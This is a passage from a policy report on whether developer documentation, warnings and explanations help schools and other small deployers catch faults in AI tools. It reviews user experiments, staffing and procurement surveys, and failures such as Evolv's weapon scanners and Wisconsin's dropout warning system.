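For her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning a task with several built-in ethical problems. A fictional chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use a set of 171 photographs for this software, thinking aloud as they worked. Boyd had picked the photographs so that 89 per cent seemed to show white people and 71 per cent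 seemed to show men. Software trained on them would probably make more mistakes with everyone else.

Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a *datasheet*, a document that answers standard questions about a dataset, such as where the data came from and who is included. In this datasheet, Boyd disclosed that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people pictured may not have agreed to publication. Ten of the 11 opened it without encouragement, although three complained about its length and set it aside for a while.

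Seven of the 11 people with the datasheet raised an ethical problem while they worked, compared with four of the 12 without it. Boyd gives no significance test, but chance would produce a gap this large about 22 per cent of the time if the datasheet had no effect. She would have needed about 40 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. The gap was much smaller for bias in the photographs, the fault that the datasheet covered most plainly. Five people with the datasheet and four without it raised that bias while they worked.

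The earlier calculation is generous because it attributes every described fault that a reader notices to the document, although some people would notice without it. In Boyd's experiment, 33 per cent of the comparison group spoke up without a datasheet, compared with 64 per cent of those who had one, a gain of about 30 points. Using this gain of 0.3 in place of 0.4 lowers the chance that a school catches a fault *because of* the document from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent.

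After the session, Boyd interviewed everyone and finally asked whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one, five of them only after this direct question. They evidently knew enough to see a problem but had been thinking about something else. Boyd suggests that simply asking developers about such issues could help a lot, and a school could add a similar question to its purchasing form at no cost. However, being asked tells people that there may be something to find, and it helps only those who already know what could go wrong. A deputy head who has never heard that missing months of data can cause errors in the drop-out tool would not be able to name that problem.

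One participant joked while reading most of the datasheet that its contents were irrelevant to the task, but became uneasy when they read that nobody had analysed how using the data might affect the people pictured. Readers evidently can take an honest "no" on a standard form as a warning. This is one reason to prefer fixed questions to Colorado's general duty to describe *known* limitations.

Four participants, all of whom had the datasheet, suggested replacing the dataset, and one participant without it considered stopping the project. Oversight requires decisions like these, but five people are too few to show that the datasheet prompted them.

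### Warnings about where an AI fails

A datasheet describes the data behind a system, but a school would benefit more from knowing where the finished system makes mistakes. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested warnings about such mistakes on 225 people recruited online. The tasks were to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds. For each task, about 25 people worked alone, about 25 had help from an AI that the researchers called 90 per cent accurate, and about 25 had the same AI with warnings. A warning appeared beside any item of a kind that the AI often got wrong, and gave the AI's accuracy for that kind, for example 20 per cent.

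Each person saw 30 items. The simulated AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary ones right but only three of the ten from its two weak spots. Its true accuracy was 73 per cent, so the headline figure was misleading as well as general.

Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy on any task between people who had the AI with warnings and people who had the AI without them. With groups of 25, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. On two tasks, people with the AI and the warnings did better than people working alone, with a likely gain of 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and 0 to 16 for birds. That comparison is a less fair test of the warnings because it mixes their effect with the effect of the AI.

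The AI had six weak spots across the three tasks, and the warnings clearly improved accuracy on one of them, telling apart two similar woodpeckers. People could do this when they worked alone, but those with an AI and no warning tended to accept its wrong answers. In the satellite task, people were right about 90 per cent of the time without help and caught the AI's errors unprompted, so the warnings added little. In the review task, people learned from the warnings that the AI was unreliable for very short reviews and for reviews full of exclamation marks, but they couldn't tell which of those reviews were fake.

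Participants could still have used the numbers. A review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right only 20 per cent of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and followed it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. Always following the AI would have got 22 right, and the average participant with warnings did worse than that. Showing people an accurate figure in the right place was not enough, because they also had to work out how to use it.

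For the drop-out tool, this suggests that a warning is most useful when a tutor could judge the pupil well without the tool but would otherwise have trusted it. This may not be the case for mid-year arrivals, since a tutor who met a pupil three weeks ago has little else to go on. The developer could help by suggesting what to do instead, such as phoning the pupil's previous school. Cabrera and colleagues recommend more generally that a description suggest both whether and how to override the AI.

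Cabrera and colleagues also observed that people who saw warnings relied more on the AI where no warning appeared, although the differences they report as significant are in comparison with people who had no AI. This extra reliance was justified in the experiment, because the AI was 95 per cent accurate on those items. In a school, a warning may be missing only because the developer never checked for a problem.

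### Shorter and better-organised risk reports

Two experiments from 2025, by overlapping teams at Nokia Bell Labs, tested whether a better documentation format helps people reason about an AI system. In one, Rao and colleagues tested RiskRAG, software that drafts a risk report for a model. It collects risks and countermeasures from the model cards of similar models and from records of past AI incidents, then uses a language model to adapt them to the model being documented and its likely uses.

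The main experiment involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for describing photographs or transcribing speech, read an account of a past incident and a risk report on each model, and could then change their choice. Everyone did this twice, once with RiskRAG reports and once with the risk sections of the models' ordinary cards. Three of the researchers scored the participants' written reasons on how many risks and countermeasures they mentioned and how well they were argued.

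With RiskRAG, developers scored significantly higher on all three measures, and designers scored significantly higher on risks and argument. The media professionals improved so little that the change could be due to chance, but 70 per cent of them preferred the RiskRAG report, a larger share than in either of the other groups. School staff surveyed on which document they liked best could therefore choose one that does little to improve their decisions.

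Developers changed their choice 82 per cent of the time after reading RiskRAG reports and 76 per cent after reading ordinary model cards. But Rao and colleagues had paired models of similar quality, so there was no right choice. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading the RiskRAG reports, which Rao and colleagues interpret as healthy caution. That may be so, but people can also lose confidence in a good choice.

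RiskRAG also lists risks that a model plausibly has, without testing the model for them. In a check against popular models' cards, one version of its search found 75 per cent of the risks developers had listed, but only 20 per cent of what it retrieved matched a listed risk. Rao and colleagues note that the cards were incomplete and that a later step removes irrelevant risks. Even so, a participant could earn credit for citing a risk that nobody had shown the model to have.

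The other experiment is more relevant to non-experts. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) condensed a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits into a card with short phrases and tables. They tested it on 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population in age, sex and race. Each person read a card about one supermarket system and a full report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. The professionals then wrote an email advising an ethics committee for or against the system, while members of the public wrote to the supermarket to thank it or ask it to remove the system.

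Two of the researchers, who did not know which document each writer had used, scored the emails out of 5. The average was 3.33 with the card and 2.12 with the report. Members of the public scored 2.92 with the card, higher than the compliance experts' 2.31 with the report. They took about five and a half minutes to read the card and write the email, compared with more than six and a half for the report.

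This is the largest effect in any of the documentation experiments, and it suggests that format can matter more than expertise. But the score measured how well people used the information to argue, and Bogucka and colleagues had not hidden a fault for anyone to find. Emails scored higher if they covered risks and countermeasures, which the card listed side by side. Emails for and against a system earned almost identical scores, so a person could score very well while recommending a system that the supermarket should have rejected.

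Some participants also found the short card too thin for a serious decision, and it gives only each model's overall performance. A deputy head could learn from such a card that the drop-out tool finds 80 per cent of leavers, but not that it finds only 40 per cent of leavers who joined mid-year. The designers could add that figure, but they would have to know which groups matter to the school. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Bracamonte and others, in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a longer one but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. Slightly less trust may be a good thing for a school that is deciding whether to rely on a tool.

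### Explanations that come with each prediction

A developer can also explain individual outputs. The drop-out tool might show that it flagged a pupil because of low attendance, and the tutor would see this without opening any document. European schools may get both documentation and explanations, since Article 13 also covers the interpretation of outputs. Experiments on explanations have had less encouraging results than those on documentation.

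Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge from written case descriptions whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above the clinicians' unaided level. Predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the harm.

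*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. In the experiment, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from people's answers without the AI to their answers with it.

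| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The same, with important parts of the image highlighted | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same, with reasons written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons look best overall because they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and it was usually right. If the AI were right for only 40 per cent of patients in some group, and people reacted in the same way, the prediction alone would lower accuracy for that group by about 5 points, and the prediction with written reasons would lower it by about 7. Explanations can therefore improve average accuracy while reducing it for the people a warning is supposed to protect.

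Lay people were also poor judges of the explanations. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from one of the universities involved, reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The explanations were probably misleading because the language model generated them to fit the prediction. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation wrongly treated the mole's shape, colour and border as signs of cancer. The drop-out tool could similarly cite low autumn attendance for a pupil who joined in January. A tutor who remembered when the pupil arrived would see the mistake, but other tutors might find the explanation persuasive.

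Expertise seems to help. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin condition from a photograph, and describe them as resilient when the AI was wrong. Digital Health Insights' account of the published paper, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), reports that the doctors gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written reasons, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasons did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely. But without AI their first answer was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so a wrong prediction could not lower their accuracy much. Jabbour's participants were also clinicians, and a biased model misled them.

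Explanations have helped other experts slightly or not measurably. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points compared with AI that gave none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant.

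Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's suggestion before or after making their own judgement. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and doctors did worse if they saw its suggestion first. Tutors could guard against this without any AI documentation by noting which pupils worry them before they open the tool's list.

### Do specific warnings help more than general ones?

None of these experiments compares a specific warning with a vague one in an otherwise identical document, so they don't directly test whether developers should replace general disclaimers with specific descriptions of where a system fails. Cabrera and colleagues come closest. Everyone who used their AI was told that it was 90 per cent accurate, but people still accepted its mistakes about two woodpeckers unless a warning named those birds.

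In the same experiment, specific warnings about the other five weak spots had no clear effect. Boyd's datasheet was also quite specific about who was in the photographs, but it barely changed the number of people who raised that fault on their own. RiskRAG's reports tied risks to particular uses and helped developers and designers, but they also had a new layout and more countermeasures, so it is unclear which change helped. In a preliminary test with 50 developers, the reports did not score significantly higher than ordinary cards on relevance to the task.

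The evidence fits the narrower claim that a specific warning helps when readers can do better than the AI in the cases it covers and would not have thought to check those cases themselves. A warning that "performance may vary between groups of pupils" gives a tutor nothing to check. It would be more useful to write that the tool misses 60 of every 100 leavers who joined mid-year, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that such a pupil will stay, and that tutors should ask the previous school about attendance. This is a reasonable inference from the woodpecker and fake-review experiments, but nobody has tested that wording on tutors.

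Cabrera's warnings also appeared beside each affected item, while people were making their decisions. A Colorado developer can put the same warning several pages into a PDF. The experiment therefore supports Calo's idea of warning people through the product more than written instructions, although it did not compare the two.

### From the laboratory to the staff room

Most of these experiments did not test whether people choose to read documentation, which is the step at which it most often fails elsewhere. Participants received the document as part of a paid task and had little reason not to read it. Boyd's participants could ignore the datasheet, and ten of 11 opened it, but they were sharing their screens with a researcher and had nothing else to do for 25 minutes. This is very weak evidence that a deputy head would open a datasheet during the busy first week of term.

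Participants also used the information within minutes of reading it. In a school, the deputy head might read a warning in the instructions in August, and a tutor might not look at a flag until February. The deputy head would have to remember the warning for six months and pass it on accurately, and none of the experiments tested whether people do either.

The participants were mostly unlike school staff. Developers, compliance experts and clinicians know more about AI or about the decision at hand than many deputy heads do. The members of the public in Bogucka's experiment and the lay people in Xu's are probably better guides to a reader without technical training, but they had no special knowledge of supermarkets or skin. A deputy head knows her pupils, which could help her see where a described weakness applies. This is the main reason to think the experiments might underestimate her ability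 to spot problems.

Few of the tasks resembled buying a system or switching one off. Rao's participants chose between models, and Bogucka's could recommend rejection, but they lost nothing by doing so. In Rao's preliminary test, the 50 developers had to write to a manager asking for approval of a chatbot that screens job applicants, so they could not refuse it. A school that rejects the drop-out tool in February may still owe the rest of the year's fee and has to find another way to identify pupils who need help.

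## What schools and other small deployers have the staff and leverage to do

A school needs someone to read the developer's document on top of their other work, and then get colleagues or the developer to act on it. Surveys and interviews in the United States give a fair idea of who that person would be. American school districts usually buy the software, so the reader may work in a district office and never meet the pupils. European schools may divide the work differently, so the American findings are only a rough guide to them.

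### Who would read the document

In a small district, the person reading AI documentation would probably be one of a few technicians. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 607 district technology leaders by CoSN, a membership organisation for the profession. Among districts with fewer than 1,750 pupils, 78 per cent had the equivalent of one to three full-time IT staff. Across districts of all sizes, 65 per cent had too few staff for cybersecurity, which technology leaders ranked as their top priority. Districts that are short of staff for their top priority are unlikely to give anyone an afternoon a week for AI documentation.

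It is harder to establish how much these people know about AI. In the same survey, 73 per cent of technology leaders said they could explain what AI bias means. But CoSN's *Survey Highlights the Readiness, Realities and the Road Ahead for AI Usage* reports that, in a 2025 survey of its members, 15 per cent considered their IT workforce completely unprepared on AI literacy and only 8 per cent considered it well prepared. Someone who can define bias may still struggle to interpret an error rate. The job may also fall to someone with little preparation. EdSurge's *Most School Districts Still Lack Data-Privacy Personnel* (2022) reported that the staff who protect student data often have little training and may hold another job at the same time.

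Teachers and tutors see the tool's output every day, so they are the most likely to notice something odd, but few have learned what to do next. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that 48 per cent of American teachers had received some AI training from their school or district. Only 17 per cent said the training had covered how to monitor and check AI systems, and 14 per cent said it had covered what to do when a tool seems to give wrong or biased results. K-12 Dive reports that nearly all the district leaders surveyed by RAND, a research organisation, made their AI training optional.

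Teachers also seem to get little advice on AI from school administrators. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman) reports that, in Gallup's survey of 2,069 public school teachers in early 2026, 18 per cent had received formal guidance, 48 per cent only informal guidance and 34 per cent none.

Among district leaders surveyed by CoSN, 79 per cent said their districts had AI guidelines in 2026, up from 57 per cent a year earlier. But *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) surveyed 1,254 school principals at about the same time, and 58 per cent said they had no written policy on generative AI. Some principals may not know what their district has written, and a district that added one line on AI to its computer-use rules could count itself as having guidelines. In Washington, DC, where 39 school agencies answered a survey for OSSE's *The State of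 AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026), 45 per cent had written guidance for staff.

Most of these rules would not require anyone to read a developer's documentation. CoSN found that districts most often changed their policies on acceptable use, followed by academic integrity. Only 19 per cent had updated their policy on adopting teaching materials or technology, where an instruction to check a tool's known limits would naturally go. Many places lack clear rules even on cheating, probably the most familiar AI problem in schools. In a survey covered in Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025), fewer than 40 per cent of teachers said their school or district had any policy or guidance on AI and academic integrity.

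Small size seems to be a disadvantage that money only partly offsets. Campos and Singleton scored schools on how far they had built AI into their work, including their policies and training. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils scored lower. District size accounted for about 36 per cent of that gap, while spending per pupil did not explain it. Private and charter schools also scored well below ordinary public schools. But schools earned points for using AI as well as for supervising it, so a low score could mean that a school has less AI to supervise.

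### What staff check, and what suppliers tell them

Chanenson, Sloane and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Privacy and Security Challenges In K-12 Schools*, interviewed 18 officials and IT staff from 11 American districts in 2021 about how they choose software. Sixteen said they considered privacy, but few could describe in detail how. Seven asked neighbouring districts what they thought of a product, and one relied on the supplier's reputation instead of checking. The interviews took place before chatbots reached schools and concerned pupils' data, not the accuracy of the software. Districts have had longer to learn about privacy than about AI errors, so their checks on AI are unlikely to be much better.

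One interviewee did catch a problem. A supplier of a maths programme asked her district for pupils' social security numbers and information on who received free lunches. She saw no reason why software would need these to teach maths, and the request was a deal-breaker. Anyone with common sense could have spotted this quickly, but the drop-out tool's weakness with mid-year arrivals would be much harder to see.

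Many districts ask suppliers for little information. About 55 per cent of districts in CoSN's survey require suppliers to provide information on a product's safety, and 41 per cent require information on whether its design is based on evidence. Thirty-one per cent require nothing on any of the five aspects of quality that CoSN asked about. A documentation law could help these districts most, because they would receive information they had not thought to request.

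Small buyers also have little power to change what a supplier offers. An IT employee told Chanenson and colleagues that "there's no option for negotiation" and that a district either accepts the terms or finds another company. Only two of the 18 interviewees, both from affluent districts, described negotiating over student data. Larger institutions can also struggle to check suppliers' claims. For *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), Kelso, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 13 technology leaders at seven American universities, who mostly had to rely on suppliers' own answers to security questionnaires. The leaders knew even less about their suppliers' subcontractors.

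City governments provide the closest look at what happens when a deployer asks suppliers about AI. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Like most schools, five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves. Some sent suppliers a standard fact sheet with questions about training data, test conditions and performance, covering many of the same topics as the EU's instructions for use. Suppliers often refused to fill it in, citing intellectual property, and employees in several cities could not get accuracy figures for separate groups of people.

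A legal duty would remove much of this difficulty, but it would not help the cities judge the numbers they received. When suppliers did report their performance, staff often could not tell whether it was acceptable. A privacy specialist said her department asked for a common statistical measure of how well a model fits its data and then wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Suppliers also tested their products on their own private datasets, so she could not compare one company's figure with another's. A head teacher would have the same problem if one company reported that its drop-out tool finds 80 per cent of leavers and a rival reported 85 per cent, since the rival may have tested its tool on easier cases.

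Two of the cities' experiences are more encouraging. One supplier of autonomous drones openly described the conditions in which its system was inaccurate, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of them. Supporters of documentation hope for this kind of result, and the hospital episode produced no published case like it. But it is a single anecdote, and Johnson and colleagues present the supplier as one of the cooperative minority. In another city, a supplier told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. City policy required an AI review before any purchase and treated that answer as unacceptable, so she was able to turn the product down without having to understand any error rates.

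Reviewers in some other cities had no such authority, and purchases went ahead even when the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards. Cities often had to sign a contract before they could use the software, and when problems appeared, three of the employees regretted the terms they had accepted. One city that struggled to reach its supplier found that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Johnson and colleagues recruited their interviewees through personal contacts, mostly from larger cities, so a small town or school district would probably have even less leverage.

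A deployer can learn some things about a tool by trying it out, without the supplier's help. The Sumner County schools in Tennessee tested an AI reading tool for five days in one classroom, and then in half of their sixth-grade classrooms, before deciding to keep it (Sequeira, 2026, *Schools Spend Billions on AI*). A pilot like this can show teachers whether a tool is useful. Testing a tool that predicts which students will drop out would take much longer, because the school would have to wait to see who leaves, and a small school has few dropouts to check the predictions against.

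Hospitals have more data and analysts than schools, but even they seem to do little of this testing. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 71 per cent of American hospitals used predictive AI within their record software in 2024. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* identifies limited evaluation on hospitals' own data as a notable gap. In the survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals reported what proportion of their predictive tools they had tested locally for accuracy and for bias, and what proportion they had monitored after launch. Surveys of schools could include the same questions.

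### How long the reading would take

The hypothetical school with 30 software products had a manageable amount to read, but a real district may have access to a hundred times as many. Sequeira cites a report by Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning platform, that found districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools. Pupils and staff used an average of only four each, but different people use different tools, so a district could still be using hundreds.

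Suppose each of the 3,001 tools comes with a twelve-page document that takes 24 minutes to read, and somebody reads each document once a year. Suppose also that the district has two IT staff who each work 1,800 hours a year and can spend 5 per cent of that time on this reading, or 180 hours between them. Two is a typical number of IT staff for a very small district in CoSN's survey, and Instructure's average of 3,001 tools is probably too high for a district that small. The other figures are assumptions.

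No law requires anyone to read all these documents, so the full total greatly overstates the legal burden. The EU's high-risk rules cover uses such as evaluating learning outcomes. Chanenson and colleagues sorted the 110 education products that American school websites linked to most often, and 27 of them let pupils register for or take assessments. At the same rate, 737 of the 3,001 tools would do so. Most of these probably don't use AI to judge pupils, so this estimate assumes that one in ten does.

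| Documents to read | Number | Hours a year | Share of the 180 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 3,001 | 1,200 | 667% |
| All assessment tools | 737 | 295 | 164% |
| Assessment tools that use AI to judge pupils | 74 | 30 | 16% |

The figure of 74 tools is a rough guess that leaves out admissions software and exam monitoring. Even if the true number were twice as high, the two technicians could read every document in 60 hours. Lack of reading time is therefore a good reason to ignore most software documentation, but not the documents that matter most.

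Before reading the 74 documents, someone has to find those 74 tools among the 3,001. At two minutes per tool, the search would take 100 hours, more than three times as long as the reading. European schools may avoid most of that search because only high-risk systems must come with Article 13 instructions, but they would then depend on each developer to classify its own product correctly. After the reading, someone has to work out what each document means for local pupils. At four hours per tool, this would add 296 hours, and the technicians would run out of time well before they finished.

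Getting rid of unused software would probably help more than reading faster. Tracy Weeks, an Instructure director whom Sequeira interviewed, called what districts have done over the past decade "digital hoarding". A district that cut its list to 300 tools would need only ten hours for the search and could expect about seven high-risk documents. Reading all seven and spending half a day on each would then take about 31 hours.

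### Tools that nobody bought

All these calculations hold only if the district knows which tools its staff use. Campos and Singleton found that 90 per cent of principals said teachers in their school were using AI by June 2025, but 76 per cent said the school had no licence or contract for AI tutoring. Some of those teachers were using AI in office software that their district had paid for, while others had opened accounts on their own.

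Free accounts are a well-established way around the purchasing process. Eleven of the 18 people Chanenson and colleagues interviewed said teachers in their district could bring in free technology, or had done so, without asking permission. CoSN reported that 86 per cent of districts had some process for approving free tools by 2026, though one technology leader said such a process works only when people use it.

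Teachers often have understandable reasons for using unapproved apps. *Investigating the Security & Privacy Risks from Unsanctioned Technology Use by Educators* (2025) reports a survey of 432 instructors in schools and universities. Their main reasons included habit, ease of use and the lack of an official alternative, and some said that administrators had forced them to use the apps. In a related survey, *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025), educators named hundreds of unapproved tools, but only 24 educators mentioned security or privacy as a reason for choosing one. If so few think about privacy, which schools have discussed for years, few are likely to look up error rates.

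Cities have the same problem. Johnson and colleagues found that most AI reached the seven cities without a formal competition between suppliers. Employees used free services, accepted donated software, or bought cheap subscriptions with a government card, since purchases below a certain price needed no review. Some cities joined a contract another government had negotiated, and often could not add their own questions about AI. The price limits exist because officials treat expensive purchases as riskier, but a free chatbot that a teacher uses to grade essays could do more harm than expensive classroom screens.

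Suppliers can also add AI to a product the school already uses. Laird and colleagues found that 24 per cent of teachers had seen AI added automatically to an education tool they were using. City employees said that some suppliers would not let them decline new AI features, and that some features were built so deeply into essential software that staff struggled to turn them off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. A school that keeps its attendance records, timetable and grades in one system can't drop that system as easily.

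In many of these cases, the school will not receive a useful document. When a teacher opens a free account, the developer may know only her email address, so the deputy head and the IT staff will not receive anything. There may also be no instructions for her particular use, as with the chatbot that ranks applicants.

Suppose a free tool does come with a proper document. The teacher chooses the tool, uses it and can stop whenever she likes, so unlike the deputy head, she doesn't need anyone to pass on the warning or give her permission to act. But she signs up much as a shopper does, by clicking through a few screens. If she opens the document as rarely as shoppers open software licences, about once in 500 times, and the other odds from the earlier calculation stay the same, she will catch a fault about once in 2,500 times.

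Documentation for an added feature is more likely to arrive, because the supplier already has the district's contact details. If the law covers the product, a Colorado developer must also report a material update. But the supplier's email might go to whoever signed the contract several years ago. And since the school would not be buying anything, nobody would be comparing products or asking questions when the document came.

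Districts can stop some AI tools from entering schools without review. Sequeira reports that Chicago's public schools began blocking unapproved AI products from their network in December 2025, and some of the IT staff whom Chanenson and colleagues interviewed let pupils log in only to approved applications. A teacher who wants a blocked tool has to ask for it, which gives someone a chance to request and read the developer's document. Blocking does not cover a teacher's own laptop at home or catch a new AI feature in a product the district approved years ago.

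## Who discovered the fault when AI systems failed in schools and hospitals

Reporters, security researchers, a teachers' union, a former employee and a team of hospital researchers found most of the faults in six well-documented AI failures, five in American schools and one in hospitals. They often found them after the system had been in use for months or years. There is no public record of a deployer finding any of the faults by reading the developer's documentation. All six cases predate the EU and Colorado rules, so it is a matter of judgement whether the documents those rules require would have helped.

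### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technology sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, the company advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, and more than 800 schools had them by November 2024.

A field test in Ohio in 2021 found that Evolv's scanners missed 42 per cent of large knives in 24 walk-throughs, according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. WCNC Charlotte, a television station, reports that they also missed one kind of gun twice. The testers' public report left these results out and gave the system 2.84 out of 3. Louisville Public Media (2023) reports that Evolv had paid for the report and that its executives could edit 14 drafts. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped to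 design the test and remove negative findings, while advertising the testers as fully independent. Evolv has said that the public version omitted information for security reasons. The full results came out because a university released them by mistake in response to a public records request from IPVM, a security research company.

An accurate sentence about how well the system detects knives would have revealed this fault to any school that read it, but neither new law clearly requires one. Weapon detection is not among the four educational uses on the EU's high-risk list, and a search at the school door is unlikely to count as a decision about enrolment or educational opportunity under Colorado's Act.

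Schools might not have acted on a written warning. In 2022 the school district in Utica, New York, spent nearly $4 million on Evolv scanners for 13 schools. That October a student carried a knife more than nine inches long into a high school and stabbed another student. The acting superintendent, Brian Nolan, told the radio station WIBX 950 that Evolv had clearly informed the district at the start that the system was not designed to detect knives. But his predecessor had told the school board that the system would stop all weapons, and the board approved the purchase. If Nolan is right, the board voted without the warning that Evolv had given the district.

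Nolan sounded less satisfied with the company in The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023), and complained that Evolv does not tell schools whether its scanners will find a machete or a Swiss army knife. Both statements can be true, since a company can say that a product is not meant for knives without saying which ones it misses. The district had also had its own warning earlier that October, when a law enforcement officer walked through a scanner twice with his service revolver without setting it off. The district replaced the high school's scanners after the stabbing, but Nolan told the BBC that it could not afford to replace those at the other 12 schools.

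In Charlotte, North Carolina, senior school officials received another district's test results before buying Evolv's weapons scanners. In January 2022, according to emails described in Vice's *‘The Least Safe Day’* (2022), a Charlotte purchasing agent asked the Spartanburg school district about its experience with Evolv. Spartanburg's test had found that the scanners detected a Glock pistol only at sensitivity level D. Spartanburg normally used level C, and even then staff had to search about a quarter of students by hand. The agent's notes went to the Charlotte district's police chief and chief operations officer. The district was already finalising the contract and planning publicity for the scanners, and later bought them for 21 high schools for $4.9 million.

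Charlotte's officials have said that Evolv was open with them about the system's limits and that they bought it to find guns. A district can reasonably buy a gun detector that misses knives, but it is harder to see why a report about a missed Glock made no visible difference. Charlotte, which declined to disclose its setting, may have planned to use a higher one. The report was specific and came from a school district with nothing to sell, so a developer's document would probably have had no more influence.

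The FTC's settlement let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had piloted the scanners for at least 30 days, presumably because they had seen the scanners in use in their own buildings. Utica's board approved its purchase in March 2022, so the district with the best-known failure may have bought too early to qualify.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

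Wisconsin has a real counterpart to the drop-out tool, the Dropout Early Warning System, which the state's Department of Public Instruction built for middle schools. Students the system had labelled explained in The Markup (2023), a news site that investigates technology, that schools receive a list twice a year with a green, yellow or red mark beside each student's name. The marks draw on test scores, attendance, disciplinary history and whether a student gets free or reduced-price lunches.

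Nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a student would not graduate on time were wrong. That is close to the seven false flags in ten at the invented school where 5 per cent of pupils leave. The reporter Todd Feathers explained in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* that the department had deliberately accepted more false alarms. This can be sensible, because an unnecessary phone call usually does less harm than failing to flag a pupil who then leaves. But teachers who see a red mark need to know about that choice, and principals and superintendents told The Markup that they had received little training on how the system made its predictions. The department had published a technical paper on the system, but in a journal of educational data mining, which few principals or superintendents are likely to read.

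The system was also wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about white students. The Markup reported that the department's analysis had found this in 2021 and that the department had not told the schools. MuckRock's *Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)* reproduces the public records request in which Feathers asked for the department's model documentation. Documents therefore helped to expose the fault, but the person who read them was a journalist with the time and skill to analyse them.

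A single school could hardly have found the racial gap in its own results. If the flags were wrong for 80 per cent of flagged Black pupils and 65 per cent of flagged white pupils, a school that flagged 20 of each would expect 16 false alarms among the Black pupils and 13 among the white pupils. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The department could see the pattern because it had results from the whole state. Of the six cases, this one best supports compulsory documentation, provided the law requires results by group.

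Schools still could not have learned from such a document whether the warnings helped anyone. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2025), an outside evaluation based on nearly a decade of data, found that the system ranks students accurately by their risk of dropping out. But according to early findings that the researchers shared with The Markup, it had no effect on graduation rates among the students it labelled high risk. In the published paper, the researchers reported that graduation rates may have risen slightly, but they could not rule out that the system had no effect.

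### Houston's teacher ratings

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly with software from the company SAS, which compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average. The software is a statistical model, simpler than most of what people now call AI, but the district depended on its supplier much as users of AI do. The model divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and teachers with a result below −2 received the lowest rating. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

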